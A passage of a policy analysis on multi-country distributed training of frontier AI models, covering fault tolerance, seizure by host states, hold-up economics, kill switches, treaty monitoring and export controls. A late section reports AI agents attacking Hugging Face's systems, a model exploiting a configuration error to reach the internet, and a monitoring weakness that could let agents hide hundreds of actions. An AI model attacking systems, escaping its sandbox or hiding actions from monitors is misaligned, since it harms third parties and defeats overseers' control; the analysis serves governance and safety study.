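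*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also reports an experiment that is closer to a withdrawal. The team trained a two-billion-parameter model with four permanent learners and up to twelve more that joined and left together, as if their chips were available only at night. Three quarters of the learners therefore repeatedly left at the same time. The model averaged 60.7% on text benchmarks, compared with 60.6% when only the four permanent learners trained it on the same number of tokens. However, the departures were scheduled and the learners returned.

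INTELLECT-1 had more trouble when four of its twelve nodes dropped out at once. Jaghouar and colleagues report that training became less stable and the team resumed from a checkpoint. The four nodes were a third of the total, a larger share than B's and a smaller share than A's. The partners should therefore expect to lose some recent work, as well as the chips, in a large joint withdrawal.

### The country that hosts the synchroniser

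Whatever the quorum is, the country that hosts the synchroniser can stop the merging by switching it off. The published algorithm lets each learner train without waiting for the synchroniser, so sites in the other countries could continue, but their replicas would drift apart. The synchroniser also keeps the count of completed steps, so without it the learners would have no signal to finish. In practice they might stop sooner, since in the test with K = 8 they stood idle while waiting for merged weights.

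The other four partners could quickly replace the synchroniser, which needs no AI chips. The merged weights and the outer optimizer's running sum of past updates take up 8 TB if both use 32-bit numbers, which fits into the memory of perhaps a dozen ordinary servers. The partners already have replicas that are at most a few dozen steps away from the last merged version. They could switch within minutes if they had a second synchroniser on standby. Otherwise, they would have to find servers and set up the connections, which might take a day or two if they already had the software.

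The running sum is the only part of the training state that the learners' sites might lack, and the partners could restart it from zero. If it keeps 90% of its value from one round to the next, it regains nine tenths of its usual size after 22 rounds, or 44 minutes if each round has 24 steps of 5 seconds. An hour without merging would also do little damage, because it amounts to 720 steps and the first DiLoCo experiments worked with up to 1,000 steps between exchanges.

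Dividing the synchroniser among the countries would prevent C from switching off all of it. The Google team already divides it into as many parts as there are learners, but relies on each part to keep running while its learner is absent. If every country hosted its own part, B would take its part away when it left, and the others would probably have to restart the synchroniser with fewer parts. B could therefore interrupt the run, but not halt it permanently.

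An operator can also keep control through the services that admit machines and average their work. In the Pluralis-8B run, according to Avraham and colleagues, a program called the Authorizer admitted every machine and assigned new workers to stages. Only machines that belonged to Pluralis averaged the copies of each stage. If the Authorizer had gone down, the machines already in the run could have continued, but nobody could have replaced those that left. If the averaging machines had disappeared, each worker would have kept its own values, and the copies would have drifted apart. The code is public, so other people could have set up both services again. Replacing the first and last stages would have been harder, because only Pluralis held them.

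### Weights that exist in only one country

A software veto lasts only while the other sites agree to keep that software. They can lower the quorum or start a new synchroniser if they each have the whole model. When the weights are partitioned, the remaining sites may not have all of them, and changing the software cannot recover the missing ones. If B's layers exist only in B, its withdrawal stops the pipeline within one step.

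The remaining countries can still train replacement layers, but it takes time. The next table shows when they would finish if B or A left on day 60. The middle row assumes that they keep their own layers fixed while they train the missing ones on all the text the model has seen so far, and then finish the rest of the run as planned.

| What the others do | If B leaves | If A leaves |
|---|---|---|
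| Load a current copy of the missing layers | day 106 | day 140 |
| Train new layers on all the text so far | day 143 | day 240 |
| Start again from random weights | day 174 | day 260 |

If a tenth of the text were enough to replace B's layers, the run would end around day 110. B's withdrawal would then delay the run by ten days rather than halt it, only four days more than if the others had a copy. A's withdrawal is far more serious because it removes half of the layers and half of the chips.

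In *All is Not Lost*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied the sudden loss of every machine that holds one stage. They consider this a realistic danger when developers rent chips that the provider can take back. To keep communication fast, developers would rent all the machines for a stage in the same region, where demand from other customers could make them all unavailable at once. Splitting a run by country also puts all the machines for each stage in one place.

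Their method, CheckFree, needs no backup. It fills the gap with a weighted average of the stages before and after it:

Wᵢ = (gᵢ₋₁·Wᵢ₋₁ + gᵢ₊₁·Wᵢ₊₁) / (gᵢ₋₁ + gᵢ₊₁)

W is the weights of a stage and g is the squared length of its latest gradient, so the neighbour that is still changing more counts for more in the average. Training then continues with the current batch at a slightly larger step size. This works because neighbouring layers of a language model have partly similar functions. A 500-million-parameter model recovered much better when the missing stage was filled with this average than with random weights, and also better than with a copy of the previous stage.

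Blagoev and his co-authors tested models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights on a single server that simulated a network. When each stage had a 5 to 10% chance of failing every hour, CheckFree trained models faster than restoring checkpoints did. It was also up to 12% faster than a system in which each machine repeats part of the next stage's work as a backup. But the average of two neighbouring stages only approximates the lost one, and every loss slowed the training somewhat.

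In the five-country run, this would help most if C or D left, because each has a neighbour on both sides and at least one of those neighbours holds the same number of layers. A and E are at the ends of the pipeline, where the basic method fails. Blagoev and colleagues' extended version swaps the first two stages with each other, and likewise the last two, in half of the batches, so that each stage in a pair learns to stand in for the other. That might work for E, but it would hardly work for A, because B's 39 layers cannot replace A's 155. Neither version can repair the loss of two neighbouring stages at once, so C and D could still stop the run by leaving together.

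### Copies of each stage

The more reliable solution is to keep copies of each country's layers abroad. Pluralis-8B shows that a run can cope with departures if enough machines hold every stage. During its 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run kept up its speed. The software sent work only to machines that responded. Each stage updated its weights once its workers had together processed 2,048 samples of text, however many workers contributed. A departure could therefore delay an update but not block it, as long as other workers in the same stage continued.

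A partner that stays in the run and performs badly may do more harm than one that leaves. In tests with a one-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered when fewer than about 85% of a stage's workers took part in the averaging. Training recovered fully once the failing workers were gone. In the public run, a worker shut itself down if it missed two out of three rounds of averaging. A government that controlled the machine might be able to disable that rule, so the partners would need their own way to exclude that machine.

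Copies also make the model easier to assemble. Long and colleagues keep several copies of each stage so that no stage is lost when a participant leaves, but their defence against theft works only if there are few copies. By their formula, keeping three copies of each of ten stages instead of one makes a small attacker about 59,000 times as likely to collect a matching set. That figure applies when machines are assigned at random. In the five-country run, the stages have fixed locations, so the danger depends on how many countries would have to pool their layers.

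A simple scheme arranges five countries, A to E, in a circle. With two copies of each stage, every country stores its own layers and a backup of the next country's, so A, C and E can together assemble the whole model. With three copies, every country backs up the layers of the next two, so A and C can assemble it without E.

A better scheme spreads the backups more widely. Each country splits its layers into two halves and stores the backup of each half with a different partner. With two copies of each half, A stores its backups with B and C, B with C and D, C with D and E, D with E and A, and E with A and B. Every pair of countries then shares exactly one half-stage that no other country has, so any three countries lack the half-stage shared by the other two. The scheme also works with three copies if each half-stage is stored in a different group of three countries.

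| Copies of each stage | Withdrawals the run always survives | Countries needed to assemble the model, simple scheme | Countries needed, better scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

No scheme can improve on the last column, because if the run survives a withdrawal, the remaining countries must hold the whole model between them. Even with the better scheme and two copies, three countries lack only a sixteenth to a quarter of the layers, which is few enough that they might train replacements.

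None of this affects the training traffic, because the backups only have to be stored. However, they have to be recent. Sending a backup of A's layers over an 8 Gbit/s link takes 100 minutes. If A sends backups continuously and leaves just before one is complete, the others have to resume from a backup that is 3 hours and 20 minutes old.

A country that planned to leave could also regain its power to stop the run by sending damaged backups in advance. The partners can guard against this by loading a backup from time to time, running a batch of text through it and comparing the results with those the country's own site produced at the same step.

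## What the power to halt achieves against a state that has seized its site

Partners who can finish a run without country B can also stop sending B merged weights and new training text. If B seizes its site, it then has to finish the model alone. This might deter a government from seizing its site, but only if four premises hold:

1. The host state wants a finished model.
2. After a seizure, it cannot finish before its former partners.
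3. It knows this.
4. The partners would really cut it off.

If they do, cooperation gets the host its model sooner than seizure would, and a government that thinks ahead leaves the site alone.

### What the host state compares

Economists call this kind of danger a hold-up problem. A company builds a factory abroad, cannot move it afterwards, and depends on a government that can take it. Shotts (2015), in *Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem*, models the government's choice. In slightly different notation, the government expropriates if

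a·P + G − L > t·P

P is the factory's profit from then on, t is the tax rate, and a is the fraction of P that the government believes it could earn by running the factory itself. G is the political gains from a seizure, such as votes or jobs for supporters, and L is the political losses, such as trouble with the owner's home government.

In the five-country run, *P* is the value of the finished model to a host that has it on day 100 and can use it as it likes. A loyal member gets a fraction *t* of this value, because its partners have a say in how it uses the model. A host that seizes its site gets a fraction *a*, which falls with every day of delay. The table shows *a* for sites with full replicas, assuming a model loses half its value every six months as better ones appear. That rate is a guess, but any steady loss of value produces the same pattern.

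| Day of seizure | A, with half the chips | B, with an eighth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73% | 12% |
| 60 | 86% | 34% |
| 95 | 98% | 87% |
| 100 or later | 100% | 100% |

If the political gains and losses cancel out, a host gains by seizing its site once the figure in the table exceeds the share of the model's value it would get by cooperating. If B's share is half, it does not gain by seizing until about day 74. If its share is 80%, the date moves to day 92. A would get 68% even if it seized its site on the first day, so it needs a larger share than that from the start.

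Shotts points out that low taxes make expropriation more likely, because a government that receives little from a factory has little to lose by seizing it. By the same reasoning, partners who don't want B to seize its site should give B generous rights to the finished model.

### A bargain that expires in 100 days

The economist Raymond Vernon wrote in 1971 that governments begin to regard their deals with foreign companies as obsolete "almost from the moment that the signatures have dried". Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, explain why. At first the company has the stronger position, because it can invest elsewhere and has skills the host lacks. Once it has built its mine or plant, the host can hold the investment hostage. Local firms also learn the trade, so the host needs the company less. The host can then raise taxes,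 impose new conditions or seize the investment.

This takes years with a mine but only 100 days with replicas. Every training step makes B's copy more valuable and reduces the work B would have to do alone. If B seizes its site on day 99, it finishes only a week after its former partners. The second premise is still true by then, but it hardly matters. For A, the premise is doubtful throughout the run, because A has half of the chips and would finish as soon as the others do.

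Smaller shares help for most of the run. If twenty countries each had a twentieth of the chips, a host that seized its site on day 60 would finish 760 days late and get 5% of the model's value. But a host that seized its site on day 95 would get 69%, and one that did so on day 99 would get 93%. Twenty governments would also each have a copy of the model within reach.

Dividing the layers works better near the end of a run. B would get only 5 to 23% of the value after a seizure on day 95, by the earlier estimates of how long it takes to rebuild missing layers. A would still get 54 to 79%, because it has half the layers and half the chips.

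The partners could also have one trusted site do the final tenth of the training and send the other sites no weights after day 90. B would then need 80 days to do that tenth alone, even with the right examples and test problems. But if C were the trusted site, it would also need 80 days, because it has as many chips as B, so B could finish at the same time as its partners. A could do the work in 20 days, but then A would have the finished model. To avoid both outcomes, the partners would need another large site for the last stage, in a country they trusted more than they trusted one another.

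### After the training ends

The American seizure that MacAskill fears in the Forethought note would come even later, when the model is finished and the partners have no training left to withhold. If readable copies of the model run in American data centres to serve users, the second premise fails completely.

The partners can still withhold the next model. Shotts recommends that companies plan a sequence of investments, so that the government always has something to lose. This could work for ordinary models, which become outdated within a year or two. It is much less likely to work for AGI, because a model that can do AI research might build its own successor.

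MacAskill's plan also makes the finished model more valuable to a government that seizes it. He wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without losing its lead. A government that took over the project would inherit this lead, and its former partners would have no comparable model because they had agreed not to train one.

He does list threats that other countries could make to bring the United States into the project. They could refuse to supply chips and chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI, or forbid their citizens to work on it. Some might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. The partners could use the same measures after a seizure, but a chip embargo takes months or years to have much effect, while the government that seized the site can use the model at once.

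### Governments with other aims or wrong beliefs

Some governments would seize a site for reasons that have little to do with finishing the model. Shotts notes that a government may expropriate a company to please voters even if it expects to lose money. A host might also want to stop a project it considers dangerous, or be content with an unfinished model. The partners would not punish such a government by finishing first, and could only limit the damage, for example by keeping backups elsewhere.

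Other governments may misjudge their chances. In Shotts's model, *a* is what the government believes it can achieve, and politicians can be overconfident. *Under One Roof* (Johns and Wellhausen 2016) describes a government that changed its mind. In October 2014 Romania seized assets of the Russian oil company Lukoil, which forced a refinery to close, and threatened to nationalise it. The Russian ambassador warned that this would disrupt Lukoil's whole chain of businesses in Romania. After a week Romania let the refinery reopen.

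Romania could undo its mistake by letting Lukoil back in, but B cannot convincingly return weights that it may have copied. Its partners therefore have to persuade it beforehand that seizing its site would be a mistake. They could have each site train alone for a day and measure its progress, though this would also give B's staff useful practice at training alone.

### Whether the partners would cut the host off

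Carrying out the threat can also delay the partners. If A seizes its site on day 60 and the others exclude it, they finish on day 140. If they quickly make a deal and take A back, they can finish around day 100, saving up to 40 days. Bargaining with B would save them only six. The threat is therefore least credible against A, the host that is hardest to deter.

Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* tells how King Stephen of England held the young William Marshal hostage to guarantee his father's good behaviour. The father, John, broke his word and prepared for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could make more sons, but Stephen could not bring himself to kill William. Friedman's main lesson is that Stephen overestimated the boy's value to his father, but the story also shows that a threat can fail because the person who made it is unwilling to carry it out.

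Modern governments and companies are often forgiving as well. When Bolivia nationalised the gas investments of Brazil's state-owned oil company, Petrobras, President Lula chose not to press Bolivia to reverse the decision, according to Shotts. Wellhausen, in *International Investment Law and Foreign Direct Reinvestment*, finds that investors who had taken a host state to arbitration reinvested there at least 31% of the time between 1990 and 2015. Some may have had good reason to return, for example because the state had paid them, but B could still reasonably expect some of its partners to want to work with it again.

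The partners can make exclusion automatic. The United States tried something similar with the Hickenlooper Amendment, which was meant to commit the government to cut off foreign aid to states that expropriated American property. A treaty among the five countries could require that a seized site leave the run at once and return only if the other four agree. Any one of the four could then block a deal with A, but the treaty would not stop them from readmitting A if they all wanted to.

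### Companies with plants in several countries

Vernon's theory fits mines and oil wells best. Hajzler (2011), in *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, reports that governments expropriate foreign mining and petroleum companies more often than other foreign companies, even after allowing for how much investment these industries attract. Tests in manufacturing gave much weaker support. Eden and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which Stephen Kobrin found that host countries did not generally gain bargaining power over foreign manufacturers, particularly in high technology. They also cite a study of American, British and other European subsidiaries in India between 1973 and 1985, in which companies with more advanced technology kept better terms over the long run.

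Eden and colleagues list several possible reasons. Manufacturing plants are often smaller and easier to move than mines, their owners' knowledge is harder to copy, and the host may want to keep receiving new technology. A company can also spread its plants over several countries so that no single government can seize them all. Shotts adds that a government gains little by seizing a plant that makes specialised parts for its parent company, but gains a lot by seizing one whose product has many buyers.

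This supports splitting a run, but only indirectly. High-technology companies differ from mines in many ways, so their secrets may have protected them more than their geography did. Johns and Wellhausen provide more direct evidence on supply chains, but they study links within the host country. They found that American companies brought fewer arbitration cases against countries where American supply chains were more active. Their survey of American subsidiaries in Russia and interviews in Azerbaijan also supported the idea that such links protect companies. They argue that a seizure hurts the company's local suppliers and customers, who then put pressure on their own government.

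A data centre that trains a model for foreign partners may have few local customers. The partners could change this by reserving some of its capacity for companies in the host country. Johns and Wellhausen's model also suggests a disadvantage of having many partners. If the same total interest in protecting a company is spread over more firms, each is more tempted to leave the effort to the others. Twenty countries sharing a training run might have the same problem when they have to punish one of them.

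Chile's copper industry shows that determined allies can help a company win compensation for a seizure even when they cannot prevent it. The American company Kennecott bought insurance from its own government on terms that would bring several agencies to its aid. It also wrote its contracts with European and Japanese customers so that they would have reason to put pressure on Chile. Chile still nationalised Kennecott's mine in 1971, but paid nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another American company, had no such alliances and received nothing.

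How far this evidence applies to AI depends mainly on what the site holds. A site with an eighth of the model's layers resembles a plant that makes specialised parts, as Nexperia's packaging plant did. A site with a full replica is closer to an oil well, because the host can use the weights on any large enough group of chips. In one respect, such a site is also easier to exploit than a high-technology factory, because anyone with access to readable weights can copy them within minutes, while a factory's most valuable knowledge is often in its engineers' heads.

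### Giving hostages

The economist Oliver Williamson proposed that people can make promises credible by voluntarily giving a hostage, something they will lose if they break their word. Parisi (2017) explains that collateral is usually worth the same to both sides, whereas a good hostage is valuable to the giver and nearly worthless to the taker. Williamson's example is a king who must hand over one of his two daughters and chooses the uglier one, so that the enemy is less tempted to keep her. A taker who wants the hostage may invent a breach of the agreement to keep it.

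By this standard, a replica is a very bad thing to leave with B, because B values it as much as its partners do. Partitioned weights are much better, because B can do little with its layers alone, while partners without a backup value those layers highly.

B can also give hostages. Suppose B owns the 37,500 chips in C, and C owns the 37,500 chips in B. If B seizes its site, C can keep B's chips, and B gains no computing power. These chips are collateral in Parisi's sense, so C might look for an excuse to keep them. Rights to future models would make a better hostage, because B would miss them and its partners would gain little by withholding them. Neither arrangement stops B from copying the weights.

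### Remote kill switches

After a seizure, the host state can block a foreign command to shut down the chips. The partners would therefore need the kind of switch Bostrom describes, which stops the chips when authorisation from abroad expires.

The authorisation has to expire quickly to be useful late in the run. On day 99, A would need only two days to finish alone, so a week's authorisation would be far too long. But the shorter the interval, the more easily an ordinary network failure can stop a site that has not been seized. Neither mechanism protects weights that the state has copied, and it could run those on as few as 32 other chips. Both mechanisms also have to withstand a government that physically holds the hardware, and they become less reliable the longer it does.

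### What the arrangement costs its members

The partners can use their power to cut B off even if B has not seized anything. If any four countries can finish without the fifth, they can threaten to expel it on day 90 unless it gives up some of its rights to the model. Partitioning the weights best protects the partners from B but also leaves B most exposed to them, because B would leave with only an eighth of the layers after contributing an eighth of the chips for 90 days.

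If the run needs every site, each member can threaten all the others with a halt. At the price of the Batam site, the hardware for the whole run would cost about $9.8 billion. If the hardware loses its value evenly over four years, each idle day costs $6.7 million. Stopping the run for a day would cost B about $0.8 million and its partners $5.8 million. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion requires some credible commitment to carry out the threat. B would find it hard to convince anyone that it would leave for good, because it would lose its own access to the model. A threat to stop for a day is more believable, and B can repeat it.

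Backups and a low quorum prevent any one member from halting a run alone, but two or more members may still be able to halt it together. A kill switch that one member can use alone would give that member back the power to halt.

These dangers may also affect how much each country contributes. Schnitzer, in *Expropriation and Control Rights*, shows that a foreign company facing creeping expropriation may invest too little if its alternatives are poor and too much if they are too good. A country that could not train a frontier model elsewhere would have similar reasons to hold back chips or private data from a project whose other members could expel it.

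## Resistance to seizure against the ability to stop AI training

A government may withdraw its site from a shared run because it wants the model for itself, or because it thinks the training has become dangerous and everyone should stop. Either way, the other sites lose the same chips. If the run can continue without any one country, then no single country can end it by withdrawing, even for safety reasons.

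If a training run can continue after any s countries withdraw, stopping it takes at least s + 1 countries. The partners can choose s, but they cannot protect the run against the loss of any one country and also let one country stop it.

If countries hold replicas of the model and the run needs only a low quorum of them, or if the model's layers are divided among countries with backups abroad, training can continue after the loss of one country, so no country can stop it alone. If the layers are divided without backups, any country can stop the run by leaving, but a seizure, power failure or drone strike in one country can also stop it.

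Putting the whole run in one country would not avoid the problem, because the host could then stop the training within minutes or keep the model, and the other partners could do neither.

A treaty could try to distinguish a government that wants to finish the model alone from one that fears the model. For example, it might let any country order a halt if that country first shut down its own site and let inspectors confirm this. The first government could not then use its site to get ahead, while the second would give up nothing it wanted. But a government could still use the rule to extort concessions, and the others could ignore the order because their sites could continue training without the one that had shut down.

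### The loss of an off switch

Critics of splitting training across countries worry that it will leave nobody able to switch off a dangerous model. Kryś and colleagues use "shutdownability" to mean the ability to stop a model's training or later use if it pursues aims its developers did not intend or if people misuse it. At present this ability depends on chips, because running many copies of a model, even one with published weights, takes specialised hardware that is mostly in large data centres where the authorities can intervene. A fully decentralised network would have no such place to intervene. New machines could join without anyone's approval, and the network would reorganise itself when some dropped out.

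This argument applies only in part to a run shared by governments, because such a run has a coordinator and a few known locations. The point about fault tolerance does apply, since software that can keep training when chips fail can also keep training without the chips of a country that objects.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows how much international control may depend on where the chips are. MIRI is an American research organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the five-country run's total, and monitor those above 10^22. The coalition could authorise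 exceptions, but either leading state could veto them.

Members of the agreement would have 120 days to move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into declared facilities, and the facilities would have to be few enough for inspectors to watch them all. Scher and colleagues argue that concentrated chips are easier to monitor and, if a member keeps breaking the agreement, easier to disable. They also expect the prospect of having chips disabled to deter governments from cheating.

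Under the draft, a run between the two thresholds needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country can prevent it. If the coalition's technical body cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. In a run built to resist seizure, by contrast, the other sites keep training when one stops responding.

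### Which chips a treaty would cover

The draft's rules apply to any "covered chip cluster", which originally meant a group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own it. Chips belong to the same cluster if any of these conditions holds:

- they are in the same place
- the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s
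- they work on a task together over a network.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a second limit in April 2026. A cluster is now also covered if its chips together have more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

Low-communication training prompted the change. The original text already prohibited unregistered groups of chips from training a model together, but the owner of one small group could deny that it was part of a larger training run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that a determined developer could train large models on scattered, unregistered hardware, though it would cost more than training in one place. According to MIRI, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of doing this at frontier scale and makes it much easier to detect.

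Rahman also recommends inspections, financial investigations, protection for whistleblowers and a register that tracks each AI chip from sale to disposal. The register is especially useful against scattered training, which wastes some computing power and so needs more chips in total. He discusses two measures that would be built into the chips. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known locations, since the reply cannot travel faster than light. It could also require a licence that expires unless an authority renews it, much like the kill switch Bostrom describes.

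Inspectors could find the five-country sites without any of this. The smallest has 37,500 H100-equivalents, over 2,000 times the limit. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000, and are unsure about those with 1,000. Each site is a covered cluster by itself, even though the 8 Gbit/s links that DiLoCo needs are slower than the treaty's 25 Gbit/s. The five governments know where all the chips are, so their problem would be agreeing to stop them.

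### The case for a few declared sites

Without a joint project, some governments might train their own models in secret, which would be harder to monitor than a shared run at five declared sites. Members of the joint project could place their own staff at every site, compare logs and see how much computing power each country contributed. The run would also have a coordinator, who could stop sending out merged weights and tell every site to shut down.

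*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, offers some support for this view. It concludes that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common goal, because joint institutions normally give their members enough information to show that nobody is misusing what they share. One precedent is the European Coal and Steel Community, which covered industries that mattered for security.

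Harack and colleagues are less confident about rules for what data centres may compute. They think states could not verify such rules today but probably could after five years of serious effort. One approach would need purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres. It would also need a separate data centre that all sides had checked, where they could analyse secret information without revealing it. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across several data centres works with little loss, so their proposals are meant to cover small sites too.

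This affects what kind of pause the five countries could verify. Inspectors can confirm that a site's chips are switched off, but it is much harder to confirm that working chips are running models for customers and not training one. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic and believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now and gave inspectors constant physical access to the chips.

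However, a complete 90-day shutdown would cost the five countries about $600 million, at the earlier estimate of $6.7 million a day for idle hardware. They would therefore have a strong reason to use the chips for other work during the pause, which would make it harder to verify. Even a complete shutdown would not prove that nobody had copied the weights and continued training elsewhere.

### Whether the worry is premature

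Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate computing power, have argued that governments need not worry much about decentralised training yet. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published by September 2025, presents their views. They point out that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across many locations. Governments can track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of capacity. The article adds that the individual sites would still be too big to hide, and that the cables between them would require conspicuous construction work.

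The point about cables has since weakened. Covenant-72B and Google's run across four American regions have shown that distant sites can train a model together over existing kinds of connections, so such a run might need no visible construction between its sites. The argument about ownership has held up better, because these methods do not reduce the number of chips a frontier run needs.

Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning could make training harder to monitor because the sites exchange less data. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, called this highly uncertain. The question is more pressing now because reinforcement learning was the phase that OpenAI had to pause in 2026.

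### Two pauses in the five-country run

Suppose C, D and E conclude on day 60 that the model is becoming dangerous and shut down their sites. A wants to continue, and B sides with A. Together they have five eighths of the chips. With replicas, they finish on day 124, so three of the five governments have delayed the run by only 24 days.

In a second case, all five governments announce a pause on day 60. B supported the pause only to hold back the others, and it then seizes its site and keeps training. The table shows what happens under five designs. The dates for divided layers assume that the countries still training can read any backups they hold, and that they train the missing layers on all the text used so far.

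| Design | C, D and E stop, A and B continue | All agree to stop, B's seized site continues |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas, low quorum | finished on day 124 | B finishes on day 380 |
| Replicas, all eight learners needed for a merge | merging stops until A lowers the quorum | B finishes on day 380 |
| Divided layers, no copies abroad | stops at once; A and B could finish on day 180 | stops at once; B could finish on day 840 |
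| Divided layers, two copies of each | stops at once; A and B could finish on day 174 | stops at once; B could finish around day 750 |
| Replicas, chips need messages from three countries | stops as long as the switch works | stops as long as the switch works |

Dividing the layers works well against B, which would need about two more years to finish. It is less reliable against A and B together, because they hold five eighths of the layers even without backups. If they could train replacements for the missing layers on a tenth of the text, they would finish around day 130, less than a week later than with replicas.

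The last design uses Bostrom's kill switch with a threshold of three countries. If one or two drop out, the others can continue. In the first case, only A and B still send messages, so A's own chips stop too. In the second, only B does. This is the only design in the table that withstands any single seizure, stops the run in both cases, and leaves the holdouts no way to continue by retraining. But two worried governments could not stop the run, because the other three could keep the chips running.

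In the first case, A could break open its own servers to remove the switch. Its partners would probably notice, especially if they had staff on site, and A could no longer present its decision as a mere disagreement about safety. But the partners might then be unable to stop A.

The second case also shows that the threat to finish without a country that seizes its site works only if the partners keep training. B needs 320 days to finish alone, while the other four need 46 days once they resume. If they kept to a pause of more than about nine months, B would finish first. If A cheated instead, any pause would put it ahead, because A has as many chips as the other four countries combined.

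The partners therefore have to discover a breach quickly. Judging by the site at Batam, B's site would draw about 30 megawatts while training, so B could hardly pretend it was switched off. If the partners discovered the breach on day 90 and resumed at once, they would finish on day 136, long before B, but they would have abandoned the pause because one country with an eighth of the chips had broken it.

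### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A single company can stop its own training much more easily. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run and stopped some research that let models execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI has stressed that other research continued.

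OpenAI also introduced an emergency rule. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the system has probably detected a breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Five governments probably could not decide that quickly, since arranging a meeting would itself take longer.

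OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the company expected to need further pauses as AI develops. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed on 1 October after improving its monitoring and shutdown systems.

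These pauses show that an operator can interrupt frontier training for days or weeks and then continue. They are weak evidence about a shared run, because OpenAI did not need the consent of a rival that wanted to continue. OpenAI could also decide alone when to resume. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. With the three-country switch, a restart would at least require three governments to agree.

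Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can tighten the limits on training immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. The partners in the five-country run could give their coordinator a similar power to order a 30-day halt alone, while the governments decide whether to extend it.

Such an order would still depend on the host states. Around the time of OpenAI's second pause, President Trump told reporters the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to the Los Angeles Times. If A's government took the same view, it could order the operator of A's site to keep training, whatever the coordinator said.

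## Export controls and data laws that restrict cross-border training

A government can take its site out of a shared run by forbidding the operator to send updates abroad. Many governments can restrict transfers of technology under export-control law, and some can also restrict transfers of personal information under data-protection law. Legislators wrote these rules mostly for goods, software and customer records, so it is often unclear how they apply to the traffic between training sites.

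### What crosses the border

| What crosses | Export law | Data law |
|---|---|---|
| Complete weights and checkpoints | can count as technology | applies if someone can extract personal data from them |
| Updates between replicas | no specific rule | unsettled |
| Activations and their gradients | no specific rule | probably applies if the recipient can recover the text |
| Training text | usually free, unless it contains controlled technical information | applies to personal data |
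| Engineers' access | can be an export even if nothing leaves the building | remote access can be a transfer |

A site that has the previous version of a model can apply an update to it and get the new weights. A regulator that controlled weights would therefore probably claim authority over updates too. It would have a weaker case for controlling activations, which are useless to anyone who lacks the next layers.

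If the five countries exchange updates every 100 steps, each site sends 17,280 updates in 100 days. No government could license them one at a time, so the partners would need one authorisation from each government for the whole run. A government can usually revoke such an authorisation after granting it.

### Weights on the American control list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it added the weights of the largest models to its control list for the first time, under the classification 4E091. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control did not cover open-weight models, or closed ones trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The five-country run would pass that threshold on day 10, counting cumulative operations, so the partners would have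 needed a licence to exchange weights only from then on.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) let a company receive controlled weights without a licence if it was headquartered in one of the listed countries, which were close partners, and stored the weights in a facility that met certain security standards. The list included all eight countries that would join the United States in MacAskill's plan. It omitted many EU members, including Poland and Portugal, so an EU-wide project would have been harder to license.

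The rule also covered weights produced outside the United States if the data centre used chips subject to American controls, and it still applied after someone else had fine-tuned them. Country B would then have needed American permission, or an exception, to send its replica to C. Cloud companies that helped a customer from an unlisted country train a model covered by the rule risked being held partly responsible if the customer later exported it unlawfully.

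None of this took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026 and removed both 4E091 and the rule on weights made abroad, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. The American control list therefore no longer has an entry for model weights, but the government had shown in June 2026 that it could restrict a model without one.

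### The suspension of Fable 5

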